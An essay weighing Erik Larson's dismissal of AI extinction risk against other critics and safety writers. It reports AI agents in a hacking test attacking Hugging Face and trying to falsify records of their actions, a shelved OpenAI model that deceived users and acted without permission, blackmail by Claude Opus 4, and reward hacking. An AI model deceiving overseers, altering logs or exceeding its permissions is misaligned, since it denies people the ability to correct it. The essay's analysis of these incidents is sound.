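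None of this shows that AI is about to cause extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators reported no plan to harm people or seize power. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although they looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents, and they studied almost nothing after 13 July, though the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that date. The incident does show that many agents can pursue an unwanted project together for days, which makes worse versions harder to dismiss as science fiction.

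After its own tests raised safety concerns, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked of it. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was not always honest about what it had done, and sometimes proceeded without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was worse than its predecessor in both respects, though better at finishing difficult tasks without help.

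OpenAI made a model more capable but unintentionally less obedient, and its staff noticed and stopped the release. This fits the view that developers can find and correct such faults before they become catastrophic.

### A sceptical argument that does not depend on life

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, trust this kind of correction. They have a commercial interest, and they open their November 2025 essay by remarking that critics say their work will destroy the world. Their case against Yudkowsky and Soares is still better than Larson's, because it is about evidence.

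Barnett and colleagues first object that the theory of alien motives makes no testable predictions. They note that millions of people use AI every day, yet we rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, since companies trained the systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, and that we should not believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

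Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human, so it is not a sign of alien drives. This is a fair answer to the claim about aliens, but it is not very reassuring, because a superintelligence with the motives of a human blackmailer would still be dangerous.

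Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream, and that an AI's preferences will be just as hard to predict. But evolution acts only on genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts the whole network directly. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like bringing up a child. Someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. The difference between training and evolution weakens the case that an AI's motives will be wildly unpredictable. It does not address the coding agent's problem, which comes from rewarding the wrong thing.

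The most important disagreement is about whether engineers could correct a failure once AI is powerful enough to kill us. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could not, so they must solve the problem before then. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down and still can't take over the world. During that period people could observe problems and fix them, as they did with cars and planes.

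The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this picture, and the Hugging Face attack partly fits it too. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a system games its score, among the most plausible future risks. But correction works only if people can see what went wrong, and the agents in July were already trying to falsify the record. The risk of extinction depends far more on whether developers can keep catching such attempts as AI grows more capable than on whether a machine is alive.

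Larson could adopt most of this argument, but he would first have to drop his comparison of AI to a calculator. Barnett and colleagues explain the behaviour of AI systems by "human drives", and Larson denies that machines have any.

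## Which dangers he takes seriously, and what he says of those who warn of extinction

In his 2015 *Atlantic* essay, *Questioning the Hype About Artificial Intelligence*, Larson argued that people who fear superintelligence and people who look forward to intelligent machines both wrongly assume that AI is coming quickly and that there is compelling evidence of "truly intelligent computers". The optimists he named were Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, who expected machines to take over boring and dangerous jobs and thought this mostly good. The prophets of doom he named included Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk, who had speculated that superintelligent machines might reduce people to pets.

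The evidence was thin in 2015. Larson's examples of supposedly smart technology were Siri, Google Now and self-driving cars, and he was right that none of them showed anything like human intelligence. But the fear of superintelligence doesn't depend on its coming soon. Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be near. A city that expects an earthquake at some unknown time in the next century has good reason to write building codes now. Larson himself holds that nobody can say when AGI will arrive, so he can't dismiss the warnings by saying it is far away.

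He also wrote that if computers can never have real intelligence, hype about smart robots "can only do harm". That may well be true, but if machines turn out to be capable after all, some of what he called hype will have been useful warning.

### Myth and anthropomorphism

Larson later became harsher. In 2023 he told Moritz that "people just love talking about existential threats". He compared the self-improving machine to Frankenstein's monster, which scientific work brings to life, and said the idea persists in the human psyche but has nothing to do with science. A year later he dismissed the concern with existential risk as "wasted energy".

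Larson made this argument most carefully in August 2025, when he reviewed *Mindless*, the economist Robert Skidelsky's book about life in a civilisation built around machines. Mind Matters News' *Erik J. Larson Reviews Sobering Recent Book on AI Shaping Society* (2025) reprints the passage. Larson writes that the story of an AI apocalypse lasts because it draws on "a much older mythology", and that there is no evidence of machines "coming alive". He argues that even the most technical versions, which discuss alignment, "smuggle in a theory of mind" although they are presented as being only about optimisation.

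The remark about mythology is a weak argument. People told stories of plagues sent by angry gods, and plagues were real. A fear can spread easily because it resembles an old story, whether or not it is justified.

Larson's own example also fits his account badly. In his book, he says the robots in *R.U.R.*, the 1921 Czech play that gave us the word "robot", lack feelings but get "disgruntled somehow anyway". In her review of the book, *Ghosts in the machine*, Ellen Broad (2021) points out that the play explains why they become disgruntled. The makers altered the robots to feel pain, so that they would have fewer factory accidents, and let them read the factory library. As the robots rebel, the makers ask which of their own decisions caused it. So the play is partly about engineers who change a product for a sensible reason and get a result they did not want, which is close to what people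 now mean by misalignment.

Larson's charge about a theory of mind is better, because it anticipates the usual reply to his calculator argument. One can test the charge by trying to describe the danger without mental words. This is possible for Russell's coffee robot, which only compares plans by their chance of success. Larson describes a different story, in which AIs "go rogue" and decide that they don't want us. Some people do tell it that way, though Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not.

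### The harms he names

Larson warns mainly of people with bad intentions rather than rogue AI. According to Mind Matters News, he told Jesse Wright in 2024 that somebody would get control of powerful systems and direct them towards "ruining the markets, bringing down the power grid".

Both kinds of attack are possible without AI. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Trading programs reacted to the report and then to one another's selling, and American shares lost more than $100 billion within minutes before recovering. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, after months inside the electricity companies' networks. AI could make such attacks more common by doing the slow, skilled work of finding a way in and moving from one machine to the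 next. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, could break into a hardened simulated company network without human help.

In his 2022 *Current Affairs* interview, Larson discussed military and police uses of AI, which can be dangerous even when the machine isn't very intelligent. Suppose the police compare the faces of 100,000 people at a stadium with a photograph of one suspect, using a program that wrongly matches one face in 10,000. It will pick out about ten innocent people and at most one guilty one. If officers trust the program, each of the ten may face arrest. Some systems are much worse. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mentions software that supposedly predicts from a picture of someone's face whether they are a criminal. A better program would reduce false arrests, but it would also make it easier for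 a government to track everyone.

Larson also worries about the power of large companies. He told Moritz that the web began as a decentralised place where anyone could publish, but that by about 2009 a few giant corporations had taken it over. He said such companies protect their profits and have no interest in a real innovation that might bankrupt them. He also thinks the technology favours them. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters News' *So After Big Tech's Play Worlds Are Played Out… Where Are We?* (2022), he describes a "bureau of statistics" mindset that has spread from technology companies to government, science, medicine and insurance. Institutions that think this way collect data centrally and need enormous computing power to use it, so they come to depend on whoever owns the computers.

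OpenAI's history supports only part of this. The company was a fairly small laboratory when it released ChatGPT, which threatened Google's search business, so the incumbents had not shut out innovation. But it could not have trained its models without billions of dollars from Microsoft.

Larson is less worried about jobs than many critics are. He expects automation to create more work than it destroys, but thinks it makes the work worse. He gave Moritz the example of doctors who complain that they have to type during appointments and can't look at the patient. In *Back to the Fifties*, a 2023 essay in American Affairs, he compared the present to the 1950s, when optimism about technology also hid a great deal of alienation.

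Larson also complains that hype deprives fundamental research of support. He told Wright that the past decade had been one of the least innovative in a long time, and that it was "sort of dangerous" for everybody to believe the opposite. In his view, researchers spend a lot of money and energy on small changes to neural networks, and people mistake this for progress in understanding. There must be some truth in this complaint, because a student who spends five years on language models can't spend those years on abductive inference. It's less clear that the money would have gone to other research, since investors hoping for the next ChatGPT might have put it into property instead.

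The claim about innovation is also hard to believe. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network for predicting protein shapes, won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Larson argued that AI would probably fail on proteins with no fixed shape. According to Mind Matters News, the biophysicist Jed Macosko replied that AlphaFold was "a true revolution" and would eventually resolve many questions about those proteins too.

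Larson's most original worry, which he and Angus Fletcher set out in *Wired*, is about what AI does to people who work around it. As Mind Matters News summarises it, they argue roughly that AI breaks when it meets ambiguity, so its designers try to remove ambiguity from the world. Most of the ambiguity comes from people, they reason, so institutions make people more regular, with numerical assessments at school and standard procedures at work. A job applicant does this to herself when she rewrites her CV to include the keywords a program is scanning for, which makes it easier for the program to read but less informative about her.

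The view of people as poor computers makes this seem reasonable. If a person is only a source of data, nothing important is lost when she becomes more predictable. Larson attacked this view in his first *Colligo* post, quoted in Mind Matters News' *Against the Tyranny of Data* (2023). The historian Yuval Noah Harari had called the belief that everything is data, including ourselves, "Dataism". Larson answered that this belief is either "vacuously true or almost certainly false". We can record facts about anything, but that doesn't mean a person is only a collection of recorded facts.

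Larson's worry applies whether or not AI is intelligent, so the progress of 2026 does not refute it. But that progress does change the mechanism. A language model that can read a messy, unusual CV gives applicants less reason to write a uniform one. However, people may defer more readily to a more capable system, which is the danger he took from the technologist Jaron Lanier in 2015. Lanier suggested that when progress in AI becomes the benchmark, we begin to put our tools above ourselves.

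### Critics who put present harms first

Larson does not seem to have replied directly to the pause letter or the extinction statement of 2023, or to have debated any specific person who warns of AI risk. Others who put present harms first did reply. PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker said it distracted the public and regulators from biased algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and the climate damage caused by computing. Dan Hendrycks, whose center published the statement, answered that it would be equally reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

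Hendrycks has the stronger argument on this limited point. A government can regulate police software and also require companies to test dangerous models. Talk about extinction could distract from present harms because attention is limited, but Baker would need to show that it caused some measure against those harms to fail. The pause letter also called for watermarks and legal liability, which would help against harms that already exist.

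Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make a case like Baker's in *The AI Con*. In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, they say one would expect people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" to be working as hard as possible for decarbonisation. Larson made a similar complaint in 2015, writing that talk of an existential threat from AI was eclipsing concern about the climate and nuclear war. He reviewed their book warmly in October 2025. In the extract on the book's website, he praises its comic tone and says the fight over AI is also about "language, labor, and the stories we choose to tell".

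Larson is an ally of Bender and Hanna but doesn't fully agree with them. Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" began as marketing and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Larson also complains that the field has never explained what the "I" in AI means, but he thinks abduction is a real ability that machines lack and researchers should study. Bender and Hanna care most about workers and the people whom automated systems treat unfairly, while Larson cares most about culture, science and the standing of the human mind.

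Broad's main criticism concerns this difference. Larson explains at length why Google Translate misread "pen" as a writing instrument in "the box is in the pen". The program chose the word's most common meaning, although a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. It changed "she" to "he" in "she is a doctor" for the same reason, since male doctors are more common in the text it learned from. Larson discusses the first error but leaves out the second, and mentions "problematic bias" only briefly, among the things it has "become trendy" to worry about.

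Broad finds the omission odd, since biased output would have helped Larson's case against the machines. She thinks he left it out because he looks too much at the tools and too little at the people who choose the data and deploy the systems. This seems right, and it also applies to his view of extinction. He asks whether a machine could come alive, but not what its makers' choices would lead it to do.

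Skidelsky is closer to Larson on superintelligence but not on the danger to human life. The Spectator Australia's *The balance of power between humans and machines* (2023) reports that he dismisses annihilation by a superintelligent computer on the grounds that, according to science, "we cannot create such a being". Yet in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, Skidelsky (2024) names four man-made threats to "life itself": nuclear war, global warming, engineered pandemics and dependence on networks. A person could use AI to design a pathogen or attack a network, so his position still leaves room for AI to contribute to a catastrophe.

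### Misuse as an existential risk

Larson treats misuse as the real danger and existential risk as the imaginary one, but the two overlap, because whether a person or a machine is responsible for a disaster is a separate question from how bad it is. Misuse includes a blackout caused by criminals, which a country would survive, but it might also include an engineered pandemic that humanity would not survive. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone's orders, and the harm they did was nowhere near existential.

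Many in the AI safety community already count misuse among their concerns. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations, and rogue AI. They discuss concentration of power under malicious use. Larson has a milder form of that concern, about companies that block competitors. A regime that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would be an existential risk even if everyone lived, because humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

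Some of the dangers Larson lists also worry those who warn of extinction. The power grid attack he describes is probably not an existential risk by itself, since some places would keep their power and others could restore it. But to dismiss existential risk altogether, he would have to show that people using AI could never cause a disaster on that scale, and he does not seem to have tried.

His warning about bad actors is also hard to reconcile with his low opinion of AI. Power companies and banks try to fix the flaws they know about, so an attacker will often need one that nobody has noticed. An AI that can find such a flaw is handling novelty, which Larson says machine learning cannot do. He could answer that a criminal would supply the new idea and use AI only for speed, but that would imply that AI is less dangerous than he suggests and less capable than the models the UK institute tested.

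The distinction between misuse and misalignment still matters in practice. An engineer who worries only about misalignment wants an AI that does what it is told, but such an AI is worse than a disobedient one if its user wants to cause a blackout. Nielsen further argues that much alignment research, though well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. An AI that reliably follows instructions is more useful, so companies have more reason to build it. Larson's emphasis on bad actors usefully corrects the view that obedience would make AI safe.

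Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, shares Larson's disbelief but draws a different practical lesson. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether it is possible. He still wants intervention against OpenAI and Anthropic, because he thinks their belief in it makes them reckless, since people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way.

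His example is the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI took an ordinary kind of agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released a large number of them into a poorly contained environment to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will go long enough without crashing to win a navigation challenge. Newport admits that OpenAI may also have wanted a good score to impress investors before selling shares to the public. If so, the company might have run the same test even if it didn't believe in superintelligence.

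Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Yudkowsky and Soares expect far worse, but they would also want laboratories to stop racing and contain their experiments properly. A government could require proper containment without first deciding who is right about superintelligence.
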